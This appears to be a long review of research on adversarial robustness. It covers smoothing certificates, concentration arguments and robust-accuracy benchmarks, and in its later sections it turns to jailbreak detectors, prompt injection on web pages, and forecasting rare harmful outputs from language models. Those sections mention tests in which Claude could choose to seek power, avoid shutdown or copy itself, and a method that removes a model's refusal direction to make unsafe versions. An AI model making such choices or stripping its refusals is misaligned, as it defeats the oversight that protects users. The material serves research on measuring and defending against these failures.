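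Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n input dimensions. A unit step toward the boundary has a component of length √(m/n) in such a subspace, so the shortest harmful change there is √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change only ten times as long. In a demonstration, they built a change entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It made a network label a picture "pineapple", although people could not tell the altered picture from the original.

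These factors also depend on how sharply the boundary curves. If r is the shortest distance to the boundary, a random change travels about √(n/m) × r before crossing it, mostly parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a surface with radius of curvature R deviates from a flat one by about (n/m)r²/(2R). The flat approximation works only if this deviation is small compared with r, so R must be much larger than (n/m)r/2. The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues requires a radius of about 5(n/m)r when m is large.

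They tested the √(n/m) factor on four image networks, using 1,000 pictures for each. With m between n/100 and n, the average length of the shortest harmful change was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. This is good evidence that the boundaries were nearly flat at that scale. The curvature condition is far stricter for a single random direction (m = 1), and these measurements don't test that case.

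By contrast, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, conclude from similar geometry that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples. Their attacks fooled a standard network on 94% of the ImageNet pictures they tried. For each success, they tested 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large as the smallest attack they had found. These fooled the network on only 2.5% of the pictures.

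They prove that if a flat boundary is at distance ε, a random change from a ball of radius δ crosses it with probability at most:

½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

With δ = 10ε, this is about 10^-7 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 10^-329 for an ImageNet picture of the usual size.

The two results are compatible because they concern noise of different strengths. According to the half-space formula, noise that causes errors 1% of the time must be √n/2.33 times as long as the distance to the nearest error. That is 24 times for CIFAR-10 and 167 times for ImageNet, so noise ten times as long is too weak to cause errors that often. A tester who adds barely visible noise and sees no errors has learned very little about how far away the nearest error is. To estimate that distance, the tester has to use noise strong enough to cause a measurable number of errors, then calculate the distance from the error rate, assuming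 that the boundary is nearly flat all the way.

The CIFAR-10 results of Sutton and colleagues also show that treating the boundary as flat is only a rough approximation. Under their theorem, 2,000 random draws of noise at ten times the attack's length would fool a network on at most 0.02% of pictures, but the median across their two-class tasks was 41%. Either the boundaries curve towards the pictures, or the attack missed nearer errors because it searched along a single direction.

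### Turning a noise test into a guarantee

Engineers can avoid relying on flat boundaries by using randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. A pocket of errors too small for the noise to hit is also too small to change the vote. However, the classifier has to work well on noisy inputs. Other researchers had already proposed this defence, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) was the first paper to prove the strongest guarantee that the vote shares alone can support.

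Suppose that the right label wins a share p of the votes, where p is above one half, and an attacker changes the input by a length r. Among all classifiers that give this share, the one most helpful to the attacker has its errors where the change raises their probability most, which is as far as possible in the direction of the change. Its errors form a half-space with a boundary perpendicular to the change. The right label's share then falls to Φ(Φ^-1(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as

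r < σΦ^-1(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, no change shorter than 1.16 can alter the answer. This radius equals the distance in the half-space formula, with p = 1 − μ, but here it is a guaranteed minimum. For a given error rate, the vote is easiest to flip when the boundary is flat, so a boundary of any other shape requires a change at least as long. The theorem holds for any network.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the number of samples limits the guarantee. If all m noisy copies get the right label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/m), or about 1 − 6.9/m. This is the rule of three with a stricter confidence level. For 100,000 copies the bound is 0.999931, and Φ^-1 of that is 3.8, so the certified radius can't exceed 3.8σ even if the classifier never makes an error. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million correctly labeled copies, and 6σ about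 7 billion.

The alternative is to raise σ, but stronger noise hides more of the picture. The smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 67% of unaltered pictures at σ = 0.25 but only 44% at σ = 1.

### What smoothing certifies now

Certified results have improved considerably since 2019. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, first pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that can remove noise. They also train the classifier on the cases where the noise removal goes most wrong. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that each method classified correctly with a guarantee out to the given radius.

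| Certified radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 pictures, so the 74% is uncertain by about nine percentage points. With 10,000 noisy copies per picture and σ = 1, the largest radius that Hedayatnia and colleagues could certify was 3.2, so a picture counted at 3.0 only if the model classified almost all of its noisy copies correctly. These radii are also small to a human viewer. A change of length 1 could alter 1,000 of a picture's values by 8 brightness levels out of 255, and Ford and colleagues found that even changes of length 5 were almost invisible on ImageNet pictures.

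Sampling still takes a lot of computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input, and they show that certified accuracy drops sharply if the network has not trained on noise. Their method replaces most of the runs with a calculation that treats part of the network as linear near each input. This makes it up to 494 times faster on small devices, but reintroduces an assumption about the network that the original theorem did not need. *LipNeXt* (2026) raises another objection, which is that smoothing gives only probabilistic guarantees, so a small share of vulnerable inputs, typically below 0.1%, may receive a certificate by mistake.

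The guarantee can also fail if a system discards some of the noisy copies before the vote, for example because the classifier was not confident about them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives an example with σ = 1 in which one label wins 57.6% of the remaining votes. With that share, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. The formula requires the label's share of all copies drawn, because the proportion that the system discards can change as the input moves. The paper's corrected certificate counts the discarded copies and gives exactly 0.10 in this example.

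### Text and agents

All of these calculations need a noise distribution and a way of measuring distance. For pictures, Gaussian noise and straight-line distance work well together, because a small change to the picture shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by the same distance. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a number such as 0.1 can't be added to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is not well defined for tokens.

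*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee that also works for non-Gaussian noise, if one can bound how far an attacker's change moves the distribution of noisy copies. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programs that detect harmful requests. One of their methods hides each token with probability β. If an attacker changes k tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability β^k, and the detector then receives the same input as it would have without the attack. The share of votes for "harmful" can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^k.

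For example, suppose β = 0.9 and the detector flags 99% of the noisy copies of a request. After any six changes, it still flags at least 52%, so a majority vote still catches the request. But this guarantee requires the detector to recognise harmful requests with 90% of their tokens hidden.

Chen and colleagues obtained their main results by replacing tokens at random instead of hiding them. They certified a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. For one based on Meta's Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could change only an added ending. These guarantees cover every change of that size, including ones that no search has found. But an attacker who paraphrases a request changes far more than two tokens while keeping the meaning, and inserting the single token "not" can reverse the meaning. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor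 measure of how different two requests are.

SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once at least a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a bound based on measured success rates. This fits the known attacks better, but the bound could fail for a new attack that tolerates more changes.

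Choosing the noise and distance is even harder for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Khilji and colleagues extend their certificate to multi-step processes in which an attacker can choose each change after seeing what has happened so far. The certificate requires Gaussian noise at every step and a limit on the total size of the attacker's changes, but a malicious instruction hidden on a web page has no obvious size in those units.

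## The case that data and training cause the gap

The geometric theorems and the noise tests both use a failure rate to calculate how near the failures must be. That distance also depends on how the inputs are distributed, and photographs may be distributed very differently from points on a sphere. If they are, a model could in principle have rare failures that are also far from ordinary inputs. The data and the training would then have to explain why existing models have failures so close to ordinary inputs.

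### Measuring concentration in photographs

Suppose a model fails on a share α of inputs, and an attacker can change any input by up to ε. The attack can succeed on every input within ε of one the model fails on. Let h(α, ε) be the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of a set containing at least a share α of inputs. If h is close to 1, every model with failure rate α is vulnerable on almost all inputs. If h is close to α, the geometry of the inputs does little to make a model vulnerable beyond the inputs it already fails on.

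Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated h from samples by searching for the error region that expands least. They considered only simple shapes because checking every possible region is impossible. They also tried regions drawn by a neural network, but the results on the pictures used for the search did not carry over to new ones. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, their error region was everything outside a set of boxes. The algorithm found the most densely packed pictures, grouped them into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. It then adjusted the boxes until about the required share of pictures lay outside.

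They compared these regions with the most robust models of the time. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model misread 1.2% of unaltered digits and 10.7% under attack, while an error region covering 1.35% of digits expanded to 8.3%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, the attack raised the model's error rate from 12.7% to 53.0%, while a region covering 14.2% of the photographs expanded only to 29.2%. So concentration could account for most of the failures on MNIST, but it left about 24 percentage points unexplained on CIFAR-10.

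Apart from sampling error, these estimates can only understate how many of the failures are unexplained, because a better search might find a region that expands less. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found such regions by using half-spaces instead of boxes. They looked for flat boundaries perpendicular to directions in which the pictures vary a lot.

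Suppose, for example, that a model failed on exactly the brightest 5% of photographs. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 levels can raise a picture's average brightness by at most 8 levels, and so can cause new failures only on pictures already within 8 levels of the threshold. There may be few of these, because average brightness varies widely.

Prescott and colleagues first tested both methods on artificial data with a known answer. They drew points from a normal distribution in 784 dimensions and allowed each coordinate to change by up to one standard deviation. Under those changes, any region containing 5% of the probability must expand to contain at least 25.95%. The region found by the half-space method expanded to 26.4% and the one found by the box method to 89.8%, so the box method could badly overstate concentration. The table compares the two methods on pictures,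 with the change measured per pixel.

| Pictures and largest change | Target size of error region | Expanded size, boxes (2019) | Expanded size, half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

An expanded region is always at least as large as the original, so the half-space results are close to the lowest possible. On the 500-dimensional sphere, by contrast, expanding any set that covers 1% of the sphere by a distance of 0.2 makes it cover about 98%. The near-match on MNIST in 2019 also came from the crude search. For changes of this size, concentration of measure explains very little of the vulnerability of image networks.

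### Errors on ambiguous pictures

A region such as "the brightest 5%" shows that errors could be isolated, but no trained network makes errors of that kind. Zhang and Evans (2021) make this objection in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, with an example in which two classes form bell-shaped clusters. The error region that expands least lies on the far side of one cluster, away from the other class. Points there are the easiest to classify, and a trained model is more likely to fail near the border between the clusters.

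To get a more realistic limit, they required the error region to contain pictures that people find ambiguous. They used an existing collection of labels that many people had given to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. A picture's label uncertainty is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

If 70% of people call a picture a cat, which is its official label, and 25% call it a dog, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.55. The uncertainty ranges from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different one. The average was below 0.1 for all the test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the pictures that leading robust models misclassified.

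Zhang and Evans therefore searched for the least expanding region with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a model that misclassifies 8% of unaltered pictures, they estimated that accuracy under attack could reach about 82%, again with changes of up to 8 levels. Without the ambiguity requirement, the estimate was 90%. The best model at the time reached 66%, so it failed on 34% of pictures under attack. By these estimates, ordinary errors accounted for 8 of those 34 points, concentration alone for 2, and the ambiguity requirement for another 8. Neither the pictures nor their labels explained the remaining 16 points.

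The 82% ceiling might not apply to a future network that makes different errors, because the requirement describes the errors that existing networks make. The search may also have missed better regions, in which case the ceiling would be higher even for networks like today's.

Letting a model decline to answer on ambiguous pictures brought a small gain. When Zhang and Evans removed the most ambiguous 2% of the test pictures, one network's accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The most it could have risen to was 60.7%, even if the network had failed on every removed picture.

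### Data in a tiny part of the space

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its inputs in a tiny fraction of the available volume.

The proof is short. Scale the inputs so that they fit in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and let R be the region that a classifier labels "cat". A cat picture is safe from changes of length ε only if everything within ε of it is also in R. Call the set of such points S. Expanding S by ε gives a set that still fits inside R. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem on the volume of expanded sets, then gives

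Vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)^n × Vol(R) ≤ e^(−nε) × Vol(R).

For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the safe points occupy at most about 10^-133 of the region labelled "cat". If the classifier is robust on 99% of cats, then 99% of cats lie in that tiny set.

Pal and colleagues call data "concentrated" when most of the probability sits in very little volume. This is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, which is about how close inputs are to other sets. Data can have both properties. For example, the two spheres that Gilmer and colleagues studied have no volume in 500-dimensional space, yet concentration of measure applies on them.

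Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if each class has its own small region and those regions stay mostly separate when expanded by 2ε. The classifier gives each label to everything within ε of that class's region. Low volume alone would not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could share the same small region.

They also constructed an example on the sphere where the inevitability theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not rule out a robust classifier. One class lies entirely within 0.1 of a point P. Its density becomes infinite towards P, so the theorem guarantees nothing for it. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, a classifier could put its boundary at a distance of 0.8 from P. No change shorter than 0.7 would then move a point of the packed class across the boundary. A change of 0.6 could move fewer than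 one in 10,000 points of the other class across it, because nearly all of them lie close to the equator, with P as the pole.

The result shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how to find one. It is also not very informative when a trivial classifier is robust. If 95% of pictures show dogs, a program that always answers "dog" is 95% accurate under any attack, wherever the pictures lie in the input space.

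### Errors just off the data

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a curved sheet with k dimensions inside a space with many more. The codimension is the number of extra dimensions, which is also the number of independent directions that lead off the sheet. A classifier can be right everywhere on the sheets and wrong just beside them. Random tests drawn from the sheets would then find no errors, no matter how many were run, while a search that steps off the sheets could find errors everywhere. This would produce the gap between testing and searching without any concentration of measure.

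To resist changes of length up to ε, a classifier must be right throughout a tube containing every point within ε of the sheet on which the data lie. Adversarial training at best makes the classifier right within a ball of radius ε around each training example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a fixed number of examples, the share of the tube that these balls cover falls towards zero as the codimension (the number of dimensions of the input space minus that of the sheet) grows.

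Suppose that the sheet is flat and has 10 dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 pictures, and that training examples on a regular grid are just dense enough for the balls to cover the whole sheet. By their formula, the balls then cover at most about four trillionths of the tube. The fraction is so small because most of a high-dimensional tube lies near its outer edge, where a point is inside a ball only if it is almost directly above a training example.

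This result assumes the worst about what a network does outside the balls. A method needs far fewer examples if it extends its labels sensibly, as the nearest-neighbour rule does by giving each input the label of the closest training example. For two parallel flat sheets, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a method guaranteed to be right only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour rule, which is about 1,000 times as many when k = 20. So the shortage of data depends on the learning method as well as on the number of examples.

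### Why training might miss a robust classifier

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set out four possible reasons why every known method produces vulnerable classifiers:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

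Human vision is evidence that robust classifiers exist, since people recognise pictures despite small changes. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about the data, a fairly small training set is enough to identify a robust classifier if one exists. Their method checks every candidate classifier against the worst small change to each example and keeps the best. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so 2^n candidates require only on the order of n examples. But checking them all can take exponentially long.

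They then constructed a task for which the third reason is correct. One coordinate of each input reveals the label, but a tiny change can make it indicate the wrong one. The other coordinates also contain the label, in a pattern that survives large changes but lies in a few random directions and looks almost exactly like noise. A simple linear classifier quickly learns to use the revealing coordinate, which makes it accurate but fragile. An algorithm that works from averages over the data, as gradient descent and most other standard training methods do, needs exponentially many averages to learn the robust pattern.

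A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), covers all efficient algorithms. It relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that a certain problem about numbers with two large secret prime factors is hard. The task is to distinguish truly random strings of bits from the output of a generator that looks random to anyone without a secret key. The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all strings, so a typical random string is far from every one of them. A classifier with the key can therefore tolerate changes comparable in size to the inputs. Without the key, no efficient algorithm does much better than guessing.

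Both tasks are artificial, and neither paper shows that photographs resemble them. Human vision is also evidence against the third reason, unless evolution has already done most of the computation. But the artificial tasks show that a model can easily learn to be accurate and still have no practical way to become robust, even with plenty of data.

### Predictive but fragile features

The revealing coordinate may have counterparts in real photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns along with the visible ones. A small change to a picture can replace a faint "cat" pattern with a faint "dog" pattern, and the network then labels the picture "dog".

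The main experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) slightly altered pictures so that a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then made that label the official one. To a person, most of the resulting training pictures looked mislabelled. A new network trained on them still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the altered patterns must carry real information about the classes. Another experiment removed the fragile patterns from the training pictures, and ordinary training then produced a fairly robust network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that this account also explains why one change can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar pictures learn the same patterns.

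Later work limits the claim. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes a reply by Preetum Nakkiran, who argued that some adversarial examples are bugs caused by limited data, overfitting or wrong labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether the fragile patterns are useful beyond the original kind of training. They worked poorly when networks learned without labels or transferred what they had learned to another task, so they may be more like shortcuts than general features of the objects. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another explanation, that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

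The experiment with wrong labels still shows that at least some of the fragility comes from the data, because its result is hard to explain if every adversarial example is an accident of one network's training. More data of the same kind would not remove this fragility, since the fragile patterns would still predict the labels.

### Smooth fitting and the size of the network

A network may also be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on how sharply a model's output must vary if it fits noisy training data closely. The measure of sharpness is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. With N training examples, n numbers per input and P parameters, the law is roughly

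L ≥ √(N × n/P).

On inputs that satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by only about L/√n. The probability that it matches the random noise in N labels is therefore only about e^(−Nn/L²), ignoring constants. A model with P parameters can represent about e^P meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, P must be at least about Nn/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

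If a model has only as many parameters as training examples, L must be at least about √n, which is 55 for CIFAR-10. To keep L near 1, the model needs about N × n parameters, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. These figures show only how the requirement scales. An engineer can't use them to decide how large a particular network should be, because the version of the theorem in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) divides the lower limit by 512, and further factors weaken it.

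Smoothness is also an awkward measure for a classifier, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes L ten times as large without changing any label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead used the average distance from an input to the nearest change of label. They proved that, for classifiers that fit noisy data closely, this distance is at most about √(P/(N × n)), again ignoring constants. A large average distance therefore also requires about N × n parameters.

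They tested the idea on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks of different widths, nearly all trained until they fitted at least 99% of the training data. The average distance increased with width, then levelled off. This agrees with the theory, but the fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence about the best models.

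The law may not apply to photographs because its main assumption is isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure, and the half-space estimates suggest that photographs have little concentration relative to their 3,072 dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke also allow the data to be a mixture of groups that each satisfy isoperimetry, which is more plausible, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version without the assumption. Von Berg and colleagues suggest counting only the dimensions of the sheet on which the data lie. If CIFAR-10 pictures had 30 such dimensions, the required number of parameters would fall to 1.5 million, and network size would no longer be much of an obstacle. Even if the law applies, it gives only a necessary condition, so a large enough network can still be fragile.

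### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust models with a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% under attack, with changes of up to 8 levels. The best accuracy under attack was 47% in the 2019 comparison by Mahloujifar and colleagues and 66% in 2021. Progress may have slowed, since the newest of the 98 models in this category dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first, but it has the same basic architecture.

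The best model still fails under attack on about 20% of the pictures it classifies correctly when unaltered. The half-space estimates imply that a model with its error rate could reach roughly 92% accuracy under attack, so concentration leaves about 17 points unexplained. Zhang and Evans's stricter ceiling of 82% leaves about 7 points, or slightly more, because that ceiling was for a model with more ordinary errors. Either way, better training has closed a large part of the gap on the same pictures since 2019, which supports the view that much of it was not inevitable. The accuracies measured under attack could still fall if someone found a stronger attack.

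Models do worse on ImageNet, even though the standard test allows changes of only 4 levels. The 30 models Bunzel examined average 73.1% on unaltered pictures and 46.7% under attack. The best scores 64% according to the paper's chart captions, but those captions contradict the paper's text about CIFAR-10, so that number is uncertain.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is 99.5% accurate, about 6 points above the most robust one. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.9%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model. Some of this difference comes from architecture, so Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Only two of the robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

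## The case that samples can forecast failures at deployment scale

Robustness tests measure how a model copes with an attacker's search, but most users are not attackers. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, start from the queries a model will actually receive and ask how bad the worst result will be over a given number of them. A thousand test queries may produce no failures, but some will come closer to failure than others. Jones and colleagues argue that the pattern among the queries that came closest predicts what a hundred thousand queries would produce.

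### Extending a line from the riskiest queries

If a model refuses a request once in a pass-or-fail test, the tester can't tell whether the chance of a harmful answer is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each test query and study how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 queries and estimates each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. The tenth-highest p marks the top 1% of queries, and the highest marks the top 0.1%. If these probabilities are 0.012% and 0.25%, then −ln p is about 9 for the first and 6 for the second, so −ln p falls by a third when the query is ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, −ln p is about 4 for the one-in-10,000 query and 2.7 for the one-in-100,000 query. The worst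 of 100,000 queries would then have about a 7% chance of producing a harmful answer, compared with 0.25% for the worst query in the test.

Jones and colleagues turn this pattern into a straight line by giving each query a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Multiplying −ln p by two thirds adds 0.41 to the score. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

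ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to only the ten highest scores and extend the line to the score that one query in n should exceed. They then convert this score back to a probability. The probability stays below 1 however far they extend the line.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent draws has a distribution that tends towards one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail in which ln S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this shape by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power grows. Taking the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This is an intuition, not a proof, so the case for the method depends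 on how well its forecasts match measurements.

Jones and colleagues compare the method with measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. Small errors in the measurements can change the forecast a lot. In the example above, if −ln p for the riskiest test query were 5 instead of 6, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would be 21% instead of 7%. If −ln p were 7, the forecast would be 1.4%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but the forecast still depends on which queries happen to be in the test.

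### How close the forecasts came

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries seeking information about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological threats. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and the base models from which Anthropic made them. Jones and colleagues divided the queries into tests of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then used each test to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the matching deployment. They compared these forecasts with those of a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and calculates the expected maximum.

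The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low give developers false reassurance. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

However, the misses were large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average.

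In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues also used a stand-in for harmful answers. They measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, because they could calculate it from a single run of the model. But a model could word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts did better there, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. When no test query had a probability above 50% but a later query did, 75% of the forecasts were above 50%.

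Developers may also want to know what share of queries is dangerous, for example the share with an elicitation probability above one half. The line's forecasts of this share were off by 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the bell curve's by 3.7. The bell curve underestimates the most extreme scores only moderately, but this makes it vastly underestimate how many queries cross a high threshold.

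Another useful measure is the chance that at least one of n queries gets a harmful answer when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. Jones and colleagues used tests of 1,000 queries to forecast it for up to 500,000 queries. Their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues also tested the method on queries that nobody had designed as attacks. They generated about 100,000 system prompts (instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts) telling Claude to work in fields such as sales or medicine. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When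 they combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods were about equally accurate. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in an open-ended task.

### Failures too rare to matter

Testers often look for rare failures by optimising a prompt until it produces the unwanted behaviour, or by retraining the model to show it. Jones and colleagues object that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. It can also miss failures that do occur, because it searched the wrong kind of input or stopped before reaching the worst one.

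The quadratic network on the two spheres illustrates the first problem. With an estimated failure rate of 10^-18, it would fail about once in three million years at a billion random uses a day, yet a search easily finds a failure. The second problem could arise if a tester searches only for strings of odd characters to add to a prompt, when simply rewording the prompt would cause the failure.

The objection is convincing for accidents but much weaker for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who can run the same search will find the failure however rare it is among ordinary queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts also depend on assumptions, and they suggest that developers use both kinds of evidence.

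Forecasts can also help developers plan a search. A developer with a fixed budget for red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) can buy either many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a more capable one. Choosing between them using forecasts from small samples was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When one option uncovered more than 100 times as much risk as the other, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

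### Measuring the chance of a harmful answer

To use the method, a tester must first estimate very small elicitation probabilities, which can take thousands of answers per query. For each of the five models that Angell and colleagues tested, the table shows the share of the 313 harmful requests that produced a harmful answer when the model gave its most predictable answer, and the share that produced at least one harmful answer among 10,000 samples.

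| Model | Most predictable answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the first column, but the second column shows a large difference between them.

Angell and colleagues reduced the cost of such measurements with importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweighting to estimate their rate in the original one. They made an unsafe version of each model and sampled k answers from it. If p(x) is the probability that the original model writes exactly the answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does, the estimated chance of a harmful answer is

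(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers.

The weight p(x)/q(x) corrects for how much more often the unsafe version writes that answer. Suppose the original model has a one-in-10,000 chance of answering a request harmfully, and the unsafe version has a one-in-ten chance. A tester who samples 500 answers from the original has a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones, while 500 answers from the unsafe version would include about 50. If the two models favour the same harmful answers, each one has a weight of about 1/1,000, and the estimate is 50 × (1/1,000)/500, which is one in 10,000.

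The method works badly if the unsafe version writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, because most of the weights are then close to zero and a few rare answers with large weights dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues made the unsafe versions by partly removing a direction in each model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that is linked to refusing requests. They adjusted how much of it to remove, and kept each unsafe version close to the original by blending the two models' word probabilities or letting the original finish an answer that the unsafe version had begun.

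With these adjustments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Some of its estimates were far lower, down to about 10^-12, but Angell and colleagues couldn't check those against their reference set of 10,000 ordinary answers. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes the automated judge makes carry over into the estimates.

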